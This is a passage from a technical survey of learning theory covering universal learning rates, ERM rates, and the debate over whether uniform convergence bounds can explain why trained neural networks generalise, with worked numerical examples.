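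A VCL tree, named after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone, has one point at its first node, two at each node on the second level, three on the third, and so on. Each node has a branch for every possible labelling of its points. For thresholds, the tree ends after the first level, because no threshold labels a point 1 and a point to its right 0. A class of finite VC dimension v has no infinite VCL tree, because it cannot label v + 1 points in every way.

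A class requires arbitrarily slow rates exactly when it has an infinite VCL tree. Suppose a distribution spreads probability 0.01 evenly over a node with a million points and labels them by coin tosses. About 100 of 10,000 examples land there, so the learner has to guess nearly all of the million labels and gets about half of them wrong, which adds almost 0.005 to its error. A distribution can include such nodes at many scales, with sizes chosen to make the error fall arbitrarily slowly.

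Halfspaces with an offset have the rate 1/m in every dimension. Their VC dimension is finite, and their Littlestone tree is infinite because thresholds along any line already give an infinite tree. The same holds for halfspaces through the origin in two or more dimensions, where angles replace positions. On the line, there are only two halfspaces through the origin, and one labelled nonzero point distinguishes them. The rate also depends on the domain. Bousquet and colleagues prove an exponential rate in every dimension when the inputs have whole-number coordinates and all weights of the halfspace are positive.

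### A derivation for the lowest-density cut

Finding the lowest-density cut resembles learning all functions, in that consistent algorithms exist but no sample size works for every density. Convergence can still be fast for each fixed distribution. For example, no fixed number of coin flips makes heads likely for every p > 0, but for each such p, the probability of seeing no heads falls exponentially with the number of flips. Likewise, for a fixed notch width, the probability of confusing the two notched densities f and g falls exponentially with the sample size m.

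The impossibility proof uses a new density for each m, so it leaves open whether a single density can give arbitrarily slow convergence. The following derivation shows that it can, using nested notches.

Fix any algorithm and any sequence R(m) that tends to zero. Let I₀ be the whole interval from 0 to 1, with width w₀ = 1. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Choose a sample size m_k, larger than the previous one, with R(m_k) ≤ w_(k−1)/25.
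2. Choose a width w_k no larger than 1/(100·m_k) and no larger than w_(k−1)/20.
3. Mark two candidate intervals of width w_k inside I_(k−1), centred three eighths and five eighths of the way across. One of them will be I_k.

The density is

f = h·(1 − φ₁/2 − φ₂/4 − φ₃/8 − …),

where φ_k is 1 on the middle half of I_k, 0 outside I_k, and linear in between. The constant h, which is close to 1, makes the total probability 1. This density is continuous, and its only zero is the single point x* that lies in all the intervals I_k.

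We still have to choose between the two candidates at each step. The earlier choices have already fixed the shape of f outside both candidates, so a sample of m_k points that misses both gives no information about which one is I_k. If, given such a sample, the algorithm's output lies in the left half of I_(k−1) or further left with probability at least 1/2, we choose the right candidate as I_k. Otherwise we choose the left one.

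A sample of m_k points hits one of the candidates with probability at most about 2 percent. With probability at least 0.48, the output is therefore on the wrong side of the centre of I_(k−1), at least w_(k−1)/10 from x*. The expected position error is then at least 0.048·w_(k−1), which is more than R(m_k). Since this holds for every k, the expected error for the single density f exceeds R(m) at infinitely many sample sizes. The argument also works for the mass and density measures, with larger m_k.

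For R(m) = 1/√m, the first two sample sizes are 625 and about 2.4 trillion, and the first notch is 0.000016 wide. Tens of millions of examples are enough to find that notch, and finding it reduces the error to about the notch's width. But after 2.4 trillion examples, the expected error is still at least 0.0000007. The learning curve has long flat stretches, and the slow rate is visible only at their ends.

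If the notches are shallow enough, the density also satisfies any given slope limit, and the position error can still shrink arbitrarily slowly. A slope limit together with the growth condition excludes these densities, because the notches would have to be deep but could not have steep sides.

### Four rates for empirical risk minimisation

In distribution-free learning, any ERM algorithm reaches the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor. Universal rates depend much more on which classifier the algorithm picks among those that fit the sample. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that in the realizable setting the worst ERM algorithm for a class has one of four rates, if ERM learns the class at all. The rate is e^(−m) only for finite classes and arbitrarily slow whenever the VC dimension is infinite. For infinite classes with finite VC dimension,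 it is 1/m or log m/m.

| Class | Best algorithm | Worst ERM algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at whole numbers | e^(−m) | 1/m |
| Exactly one whole number has label 1 | e^(−m) | log m/m |
| At least half of one block has label 1 | e^(−m) | arbitrarily slow |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/m | 1/m |
| Halfspaces with an offset, two or more dimensions | 1/m | log m/m |

In the first three rows, ERM does badly when every example has label 0. With thresholds, it may put the threshold just above the largest number it has seen and so mislabel every larger number. If the number k has probability 2^(−k), its expected error is then about 0.7/m. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a label 1 makes no errors here.

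In the second row, ERM may give label 1 to some number that has not yet appeared. Among K equally likely numbers, at least one is probably still missing until the sample size m reaches about K·ln K, so the error can be about (ln m)/m.

The third row uses blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on points. Suppose a block of 2²⁰ points, about a million, has total probability 0.01. As long as the sample has missed at least half of the block, ERM may label all the missed points 1, for an error of at least 0.005. Seeing half of the block takes more than 52 million examples on average, because only about 1 in 100 lands in it. Adding larger blocks can make the error fall arbitrarily slowly.

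### Curves that combine both views

A universal rate of 1/m can hide any constant. In *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, Bousquet and colleagues separate the part of the error that depends on the class from the part that depends on the distribution. Some algorithm has an expected error of at most

β·D/m + C·e^(−cm),

where β is a universal constant and only C and c depend on P. The number D, the VCL dimension, is roughly the largest number of points that every node of an infinite tree can have. It is never larger than the VC dimension. For every algorithm there is also a fixed distribution on which the error is at least a constant times D/m for infinitely many m. The distribution therefore affects how long it takes to reach the D/m curve, but not the height of that curve.

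For example, suppose the inputs are the points of the real line and 100 extra points. A classifier combines a threshold on the line with any labelling of the extra points. The VC dimension is 101, so by the lower bound of order v/m, the worst error after 10,000 examples is at least about 0.0018. Now fix a distribution that gives each extra point probability 0.005. A new point on the line can only cause an error if it is closer to the true threshold than every example on its side, so the expected error is at most

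2/(m + 1) + 0.5·(0.995)^m.

At 100 examples, the first term of the bound is 0.02 and the second is 0.30. At 2,000 examples, the first is 0.001 and the second is about 0.00002. At 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0002, about a ninth of the worst case.

The marginal distribution in the theorem's lower bound depends only on the class, so unlabelled data cannot help a learner beat D/m by more than a constant factor on the worst labelling, even if the data reveal the marginal exactly.

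### Noisy labels

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to the agnostic setting and gives rates for the excess error. Finite classes still have the rate e^(−m). Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree can get arbitrarily close to an exponential rate but do not reach it. For classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, such as halfspaces, the excess error shrinks faster than 1/√m for every distribution, though no specific faster rate is guaranteed. The remaining classes require arbitrarily slow rates. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) identifies three rates for ERM: e^(−m), faster than 1/√m, and arbitrarily slow.

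The distribution-free rate of 1/√m is again an envelope over the learning curves of individual distributions. Suppose the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and each label is 1 with probability 1/2 + γ, where γ > 0. The wrong classifier has an excess error of 2γ, and the majority label in the sample is wrong with probability at most exp(−2γ²m). With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.05, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻²². With γ = 0.005, the majority is wrong about 16 percent of the time, so the expected excess error is about 0.0016. The expected excess error is largest when γ is of order 1/√m.

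A third kind of bound, between these two, lets the constants depend on the marginal distribution but not on the labels. This suits an email provider that has a fixed archive of messages but does not yet know whether it will filter spam or flag urgent mail. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) shows that this does not improve the rate in the agnostic setting. The hard cases differ only in their labels, as with γ above, so the best rate is still of order √(v/m) for VC dimension v.

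The faster rates return if the learner only has to match 1 + λ times the best error, for a fixed λ > 0. With λ = 0.1, the wrong one of the two constant classifiers still meets this target until γ exceeds about 0.024, and for larger γ the probability of choosing it falls exponentially with m. Finite classes then have an exponential rate again, and infinite classes of finite VC dimension have the rate 1/m.

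### Prices and private data

In pricing, a seller sees what m past buyers were willing to pay and must set one price p for the next buyer. The expected revenue is p times the probability that the buyer's value is at least p. As with the mean, a value too rare to show up in the sample can change the best price. If one buyer in a million values the item at a billion and all others at 1, the best price is a billion. So no fixed sample size is enough for all distributions of this kind, although for any one of them the seller's loss can fall exponentially as m grows.

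Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, proved that some algorithm converges to the best revenue for every distribution of values. It ignores prices above log m. If the best revenue is finite but no price attains it, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. If some price attains it, the loss can be made to fall at a rate slower than 1/√m but arbitrarily close to it. If there are only finitely many possible values, the loss falls exponentially.

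Choosing the price that would have earned most on the sample can fail even for a fixed distribution. In one example, the values are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and the value 4^k has probability proportional to 1/4^k. The price 1 earns 1 per buyer, and every higher price earns at most 1/2. But in a sample of 4^k buyers, at least two have the value 4^k with constant probability, and the price 4^k then appears to earn at least 2 per buyer. This happens at infinitely many sample sizes, so the seller's expected loss does not tend to zero.

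For linear cuts, the contrast between distribution-free and distribution-dependent learning is sharper when the algorithm must be private. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example changes the probability of each output by at most a small factor. Even thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 have no distribution-free private learner. Yet Bousquet, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency*, built a private algorithm whose error tends to the lowest possible for every distribution on the unit cube, whether or not the labels follow a threshold.

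On the interval, their algorithm divides the data into √m equal cells, adds random noise to the count of label 1 in each, and predicts the majority label. With 10,000 evenly spread examples, there are 100 cells of about 100 examples each, so noise of one or two votes rarely changes a majority. Like bucketing for low-density cuts, the algorithm can fail when a distribution puts nearly all its data within a single cell around the true threshold, because it predicts the same label for the whole cell. For a fixed distribution, the cells become narrow enough to avoid this problem as m grows. The paper left open which rates private algorithms can reach.

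### Knowing when to stop

Defenders of distribution-free bounds can reply that users cannot tell from a universal rate when to stop collecting data, because its constants depend on the unknown P. For a class of 1,000 classifiers, the exponential bound requires ε₀, which the user does not know, whereas the distribution-free bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence after 199 examples. Bousquet and colleagues acknowledge that when a class requires arbitrarily slow rates, the learner cannot predict how fast its error will fall. In active learning, where the algorithm chooses which examples people label, researchers have called the sample size for a fixed distribution the "unverifiable sample complexity".

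Held-out data partly address this objection. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 fresh labelled examples are enough to measure one classifier's error to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. A user who tests at up to 20 stages of training needs 1,337, and can stop once the measured error is low enough. This rule works even if the class has infinite VC dimension, because the distribution-free bound behind it applies to a single classifier rather than the whole class.

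A test set does not show how many more examples the next improvement will take. One could estimate this by fitting a formula to the measured learning curve and extrapolating. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews such measurements and reports that many curves follow a power law or an exponential, but that performance sometimes gets worse with more data and no single formula fits every curve. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of measured curves, provides evidence that irregular curves are more common than researchers had thought.

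Even held-out data do not help with the lowest-density cut, because the user has no labels to check the output against and no sample can rule out a narrower, deeper notch in the density elsewhere.

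## Trained classifiers whose performance uniform convergence does not explain

Measuring a trained classifier's error on a test set does not explain why the error is low. The usual explanation is uniform convergence, which ensures that a classifier that fits the training data also does well on new data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs tasks where a standard training algorithm reaches a very low true error, but every two-sided uniform convergence bound guarantees almost nothing, even if its designer knows the distribution and the algorithm.

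A sample of fixed size can contain too little information for any algorithm to find the lowest-density cut. In Nagarajan and Kolter's tasks, the algorithm succeeds, as a test set would confirm, but uniform convergence cannot prove it.

### Networks that fit random labels

A neural network passes its input through several layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Practitioners usually train it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes on one small batch of examples at a time. Many networks have far more weights than training examples, so VC bounds are vacuous for them, meaning they guarantee nothing better than guessing.

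In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues found that standard networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly, although they also do well on new data when trained on real labels. A network that can fit any labels on 2m images can label m of them correctly and the rest wrongly, so a uniform convergence bound over every function the network can compute is useless for real labels too.

This did not rule out uniform convergence over a smaller class. After Zhang's experiments, researchers derived bounds that cover only the networks SGD tends to reach, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. *Distribution-free* learning of a class requires uniform convergence over that class, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still be unable to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

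### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter tested such bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 by SGD, one example at a time, until 99 percent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The margin is the output for the correct digit minus the largest other output.

As the number m of training images grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but two bounds, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Both multiply 1/√m by the distance of the weights from their starting values and by the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4 and the product grew roughly in proportion to m, which more than cancelled the 1/√m.

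The size of the mismatch depends on the training set-up. The table shows the effect of using 16 times as many examples, calculated from the measured powers of m.

| Network | Bounds change by a factor of | Test error changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one example at a time | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| Five layers, batches of 32 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.83 | 0.38 |

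With batches of 32, the bounds did shrink, though much more slowly than the error. Smaller batches slightly improved the test error at a fixed sample size but made the bounds about a hundred times larger. Using the median margin instead of a margin of 10 did not stop the growth. These results count against particular bounds, which a better choice of norm might have repaired, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for a case where no choice could help.

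### A classifier that fails on an equally likely sample

Their simplest case is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few coordinates of each input hold the signal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other D coordinates, which are far more numerous, hold independent normal noise with mean zero and variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise is close to 32.

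The score, y times the classifier's output, is positive if the classifier is right. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step per example to increase the score. The signal weights end up as 2m·u, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The signal always adds 2m·u·2u = 4 to the score.

The noise contribution depends on the input. For a training point, the noise weights contain that point's own noise vector, which adds about 32. The other m − 1 noise vectors add a random amount with standard deviation of about 32·√(m/D). With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, this is about 1, which gives the following scores:

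- about 36 ± 1 on a training point
- about 4 ± 1 on a new point
- about −28 ± 1 on a training point with its noise negated

The classifier fits all 1,000 training points and misclassifies a new point with probability about 0.00004. But if we negate the noise of every training point and keep the signal and the label, it misclassifies all the altered points. The noise is normal with mean zero, so its distribution is symmetric and the altered sample is as likely as the original.

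Suppose a designer who knows the distribution and the algorithm wants the smallest valid bound b. The designer may discard unusual samples as long as the remaining samples have total probability at least 1 − δ. The class then needs to contain only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the remaining samples. The bound b must be at least the difference between observed and true error for every one of these classifiers on every remaining sample.

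Let δ be 0.05 and draw a sample at random. Four things can go wrong for the proof:

- The designer has discarded the sample, with probability at most 0.05.
- The designer has discarded its flipped version, also with probability at most 0.05, because the flipped version has the same distribution.
- The learned classifier has a true error above ε, with probability at most 0.05.
- The classifier gets some flipped point right, with probability at most 0.034.

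These probabilities add up to less than 1, so some sample avoids all four. Its classifier has a true error of at most ε and an observed error of 1 on a sample that the designer kept. Therefore

b ≥ 1 − ε.

In the example, b is at least 0.9999, although the true error is about 0.00004. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for every δ below 1/4 when D is large enough compared with m. The designer could avoid the problem only by discarding one sample from nearly every pair, which would remove about half of the probability.

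The proof with two notched densities used two distributions that produce the same sample, whereas this proof uses a single distribution that produces two opposite samples with equal probability, so knowing more about the distribution does not help.

Standard bounds based on the length of the weight vector do no better. In the example, this length is about 6√m, the length of an input is about 5.7 and the margin is 36. Such a bound is proportional to 6√m · 5.7/(36·√m), or about 0.94, so it does not shrink as the sample size m grows.

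Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. Each input had 1,000 coordinates and lay on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell the spheres apart, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√m between 4,096 and 65,536 examples. They then moved each training point along the line through the origin to the other sphere and changed its label. The new points had the same distribution as the original data, but the network misclassified them, even when there were 60,000. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points.

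### Errors in the harmless direction

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between observed and true error in both directions. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that the proof uses a good classifier that does badly on one sample. A performance guarantee only has to guard against a bad classifier that does well on the training data.

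Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that this kind of argument can never rule out one-sided bounds. If an algorithm has low true error on nearly all samples, the designer of a bound can consider only those samples. The classifiers the algorithm outputs on them all have low true error, so none has a true error far above its observed error. But the designer has to know that the algorithm does well before constructing this bound, so the bound does not explain why the algorithm does well. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their argument covers only two-sided bounds, but said that existing techniques bound both directions anyway.

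Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, closed much of this gap by requiring one bound to work for more than one distribution. Each of their inputs consists of a signal, either μ or −μ for a fixed unit vector μ, and noise in the other directions with typical length s√d, where d is the dimension. The label is the sign of the signal. They studied the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches in such linear tasks.

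With m = 1,000, d = 400,000 and s = 0.1, a weight vector of length 1 along the signal gives every training point a margin of 1. A vector of length 1 made by summing the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives a margin of about 2. The maximum-margin classifier combines the two in proportion to their margins, with weights of about 0.45 and 0.89, for a total margin of 0.45 + 1.79 = 2.24. On a new point, the memorised noise adds only a random term with a standard deviation of 0.09 to the signal's 0.45, so the error rate is about three in ten million.

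In the opposite task, each label is the negative of the signal's sign. A classifier learned from a sample with the same noise vectors and labels has weights of −0.45 and 0.89. Its margin on the original training data is −0.45 + 1.79 = 1.34, so it makes no mistakes on that data, but it misclassifies nearly every new point from the original task. A bound that is useful for both tasks has to cover this classifier, so even a one-sided bound must be close to 1.

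Bounds that shrink as a power of the margin also fail for the same pair. Such a bound has to be close to 1 at a margin of 1.34. At a margin of 2.24, it is then still about 0.6 if it is proportional to 1/margin, and about 0.36 if it is proportional to 1/margin².

Glasgow and colleagues replaced these bounds with one that applies only to classifiers whose margin is very close to the largest possible. They proved that all such classifiers have a small error in this task if the noise is small enough and d is at least a constant multiple of m. They also proved a similar result for a two-layer network on a task that no linear classifier can solve. That proof doesn't cover the standard activation function, and they expect that with this function there is no range where maximum-margin networks do well but uniform convergence fails. It is also uncertain whether gradient descent finds a maximum-margin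 network on nonlinear problems.

### Uniform convergence among predictors with no training error

A designer can also restrict the class after seeing the sample by keeping only the predictors that fit it perfectly, as the classical bounds for the realizable setting do. The flipped sample then doesn't matter, because the classifier does not fit it.

Zhou and colleagues studied this idea in linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the coordinates and the error is the squared difference from the label. The labels contain random noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have an expected error below σ². Because there are many more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors fit all the noisy labels exactly. They considered the shortest of these vectors when there are a few signal coordinates and an enormous number of junk coordinates with tiny values. The error of the shortest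 vector tends to σ², even though it fits the noise.

Two-sided uniform convergence fails here as well. Suppose the labels are pure noise and we negate all the inputs. The weights learned from the negated data predict the opposite of each original label, so their error on the original sample averages (2σ)² = 4σ², while their true error is close to σ². Any two-sided bound on the gap between the two errors must therefore be at least 3σ², and a bound over all weight vectors no longer than the learned one grows without limit.

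But if the class contains only vectors that fit the sample exactly and are at most α times as long as the shortest one, the largest true error tends to

α²σ².

A vector that fits the data perfectly and is 10 percent longer than necessary has an error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. Neither the perfect fit nor the short length guarantees this bound on its own.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues extended this to linear regression with general Gaussian inputs in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021). If R² is the average squared length of an input, every weight vector of length at most B that fits m examples exactly has a true error of at most about B²R²/m. Fitting the noise takes a vector of length about σ√m/R, and substituting this for B gives σ², the noise variance. The bound matches the noise variance only because its constant factor is 1. An earlier bound of the same form applies to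 many more distributions, but its factor is 200,000(log m)³.

Koehler and colleagues prove their theorem only for Gaussian inputs and leave other inputs open. It is still a uniform convergence result, in a case where an argument like Nagarajan and Kolter's rules out the two-sided version. Both groups can therefore be right about linear regression, depending on whether "uniform convergence" includes classes that depend on the sample.

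### A nearby classifier that does converge

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed applying uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned classifier. They split the gap between the true and the observed error of the learned classifier into three parts:

- the difference in true error between the learned classifier and the substitute
- the gap between the true and the observed error of the substitute
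- the difference in observed error between the substitute and the learned classifier.

Uniform convergence has to control only the second part.

In one example, the inputs are random strings of, say, 100 bits, and the label is 1 if at most half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on the strings obtained by flipping every bit of a training string. With 1,000 training examples, it errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings. But the flipped strings form a sample as likely as the original, and the classifier gets all of them wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

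The substitute discards the first 30 bits of each training string and replaces them with random bits whenever it makes a prediction. It has the same true error on average as the original classifier, but it almost never errs on the opposite strings, because the random bits would have to match. Negrea and colleagues proved that uniform convergence holds for these substitutes. With the numbers above, their bound on the original's expected error is about 0.000013.

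For linear regression, their substitute is the shortest weight vector that fits the noiseless labels. Uniform convergence bounds the substitute's error, and a separate calculation bounds the extra error from fitting the noise. They corrected the theorem after Alexander Tsigler found a mistake. The corrected version needs the same conditions on the inputs as an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett and colleagues, and gives essentially the same bound.

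The approach is weak in its other two parts. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear task, a natural substitute is the classifier without its noise weights, which has few parameters and so a good bound. To transfer the bound to the original classifier, we have to show that the noise weights change the score on a new point by only about ±1, while the signal is 4. This calculation uses the exact distribution of the noise, and it proves the low error with little use of uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore argue that a bound for the modified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original does well.

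### What a bound can infer from the learned model

Bartlett and Long studied error bounds that depend only on the learned model, the sample size m and the confidence level, regardless of how the bounds are proved. Their model was the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data, and they considered any such bound that does not deteriorate too quickly as the sample grows. If the bound is valid for a broad family of distributions, then for some ordinary Gaussian inputs the model's excess error over the best predictor is at most of order 1/√m, but the bound stays above a fixed constant for most sample sizes.

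The proof treats a sample as a population, as in the lower bounds of Müller and colleagues. It draws a pool of inputs from a Gaussian distribution and defines a second distribution that picks inputs from the pool, with fresh noise in the labels. If the sample is as large as the pool, it contains about 37 percent of the pool's inputs exactly once. The model has copied one noisy label for each of these inputs, which adds σ² to its error on them, so its excess error is at least about 0.37σ².

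Under the Gaussian distribution, the sample contains no input twice, and a new input is almost never close to an old one, so the copied noise does little harm. Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise so that the model learned from the pool looks the same as one learned from Gaussian inputs. A bound that depends on the model alone must be large for the pool, so it is also large for the Gaussian. Koehler and colleagues' bound escapes this result because it uses the fact that the training error is zero, covers only Gaussian inputs, and limits the total error rather than the excess error.

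Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, allowed the bound to use the whole training set as well. They called a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. They proved that if a class has VC dimension v and the sample has at most v/2 examples, every estimate of the true error is off by about 1/8 or more for a large share of algorithm-distribution pairs.

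Suppose a learner always picks the classifier with the smallest bound among those that fit the sample. With so few examples, no learner can do well on all possible labellings, so on many of them this learner's classifier has a large error and therefore a large bound. The correct labelling also fits the sample, so its bound is at least as large. Another learner that happens to output the correct labelling then has zero true error but a large bound.

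This does not rule out a bound designed for a single algorithm. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns a rich enough set of tasks, we cannot always estimate its error from the sample. One of their examples uses parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd.

Suppose each label is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, and a learner with 50 examples assumes that only the first 50 bits matter. With probability about 0.29, exactly one parity of those 50 bits fits the sample, and the learner outputs it. But about 10¹⁵ parities of all 100 bits fit the same sample, and all except the output itself disagree with it on exactly half of all strings. The learner's true error is 0 if its assumption is correct and 1/2 if it is not. The sample is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error from the sample is off by at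 least 1/4 in one of them.

This is a two-point argument. Its conclusion is much broader than Nagarajan and Kolter's because it applies to every bound that uses only the algorithm and the sample. It does not apply to bounds that assume something about the distribution, so Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. The positive results of Glasgow and Koehler are of this kind.

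### Bounds from short descriptions

Some bounds for large networks are not vacuous. They rest on the idea that a classifier with a short description can't have memorised much. Before seeing any data, assign each classifier a binary code, such that no code is the beginning of another. Give a classifier whose code has L bits a share 2^(−L) of the allowed failure probability δ. These shares add up to at most 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

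true error ≤ observed error + √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

The bound does not depend on the number of classifiers in the class. A network of Nagarajan and Kolter's size has about four million weights. At 32 bits each, the added term is 27 for MNIST's 60,000 training images, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If a network that did the same job could be described in 10,000 bits, the term would be 0.24.

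Andrew Gordon Wilson uses bounds of this kind in his 2025 paper *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that the puzzling behaviour of neural networks also occurs in other models and that long-standing theory can explain it. In his view, a very flexible class is harmless if the learner has a soft preference for simple solutions.

The formula is consistent with his point about random labels. Almost no set of m coin-toss labels has a description much shorter than m bits, so a network that fits them needs a code of about m bits. The added term is then at least about 0.59, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be, because the true error is 1/2. The same network may have a short code after training on real labels.

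Nagarajan and Kolter list two early non-vacuous bounds, one by Dziugaite and Roy for MNIST and one by Wenda Zhou and colleagues for the photograph dataset ImageNet. Both apply to networks modified by adding random noise to the weights or by heavy compression. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models with nearly a billion parameters. They trained the models by adjusting a small number of values that compress well, so the bounds hold for models trained this way.

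In the linear task with 1,000 examples, the two-sided version of the formula holds on the flipped sample with probability at least 1 − δ, for all classifiers at once. The learned classifier gets the whole flipped sample wrong, so its added term must be at least 0.9999, and L must be at least about 2,880 bits under any code, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution. Without its noise weights, the classifier might need only 80 bits, for ten signal weights of 8 bits each, and the added term would be 0.17.

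Wilson's argument and the theorem are therefore compatible. A simple classifier may exist close to the trained one, and a short code can explain why the simple one does well. The disagreement is over whether that also explains the performance of the network people use.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The linear and spherical tasks are artificial, and none of the replies disputes the results for them. It is less clear whether ordinary networks on real data have the same defect. A direct test would require turning a training set of photographs into a different, equally likely set on which the network fails. Fresh test images cannot reveal such a failure, because the network does well on them. Nagarajan and Kolter could construct the second set for the spheres because they knew the distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of photographs.

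A successful bound would be evidence that uniform convergence does explain these classifiers' performance. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, such a bound should be small, apply to the unmodified network that SGD produces, and vary with width and depth as the true error does. It should also grow as more of the training labels become random, and fall with the sample size as fast as the error. In 2019, they found no bound that met all of these conditions. Bounds from compressed or specially trained models do not apply to the unmodified network.

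Code lengths can be used to test Wilson's explanation without knowing the distribution. For a classifier that makes no training mistakes, the added term improves to (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. To match a test error that falls as m^(−0.43), the code for the unmodified network could grow no faster than m^0.57, which is about fivefold when the number of examples grows 16-fold. Finding codes that grow this slowly would show that the explanation covers the networks themselves. Failing to find them would be weaker evidence against it, because shorter codes might exist.

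Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation should provide. Gastpar and colleagues note that a validation set measures performance only after training and gives little insight into why an algorithm works. The last part of Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), nevertheless turns to measurement, estimating a network's performance from unlabelled data without using uniform convergence.
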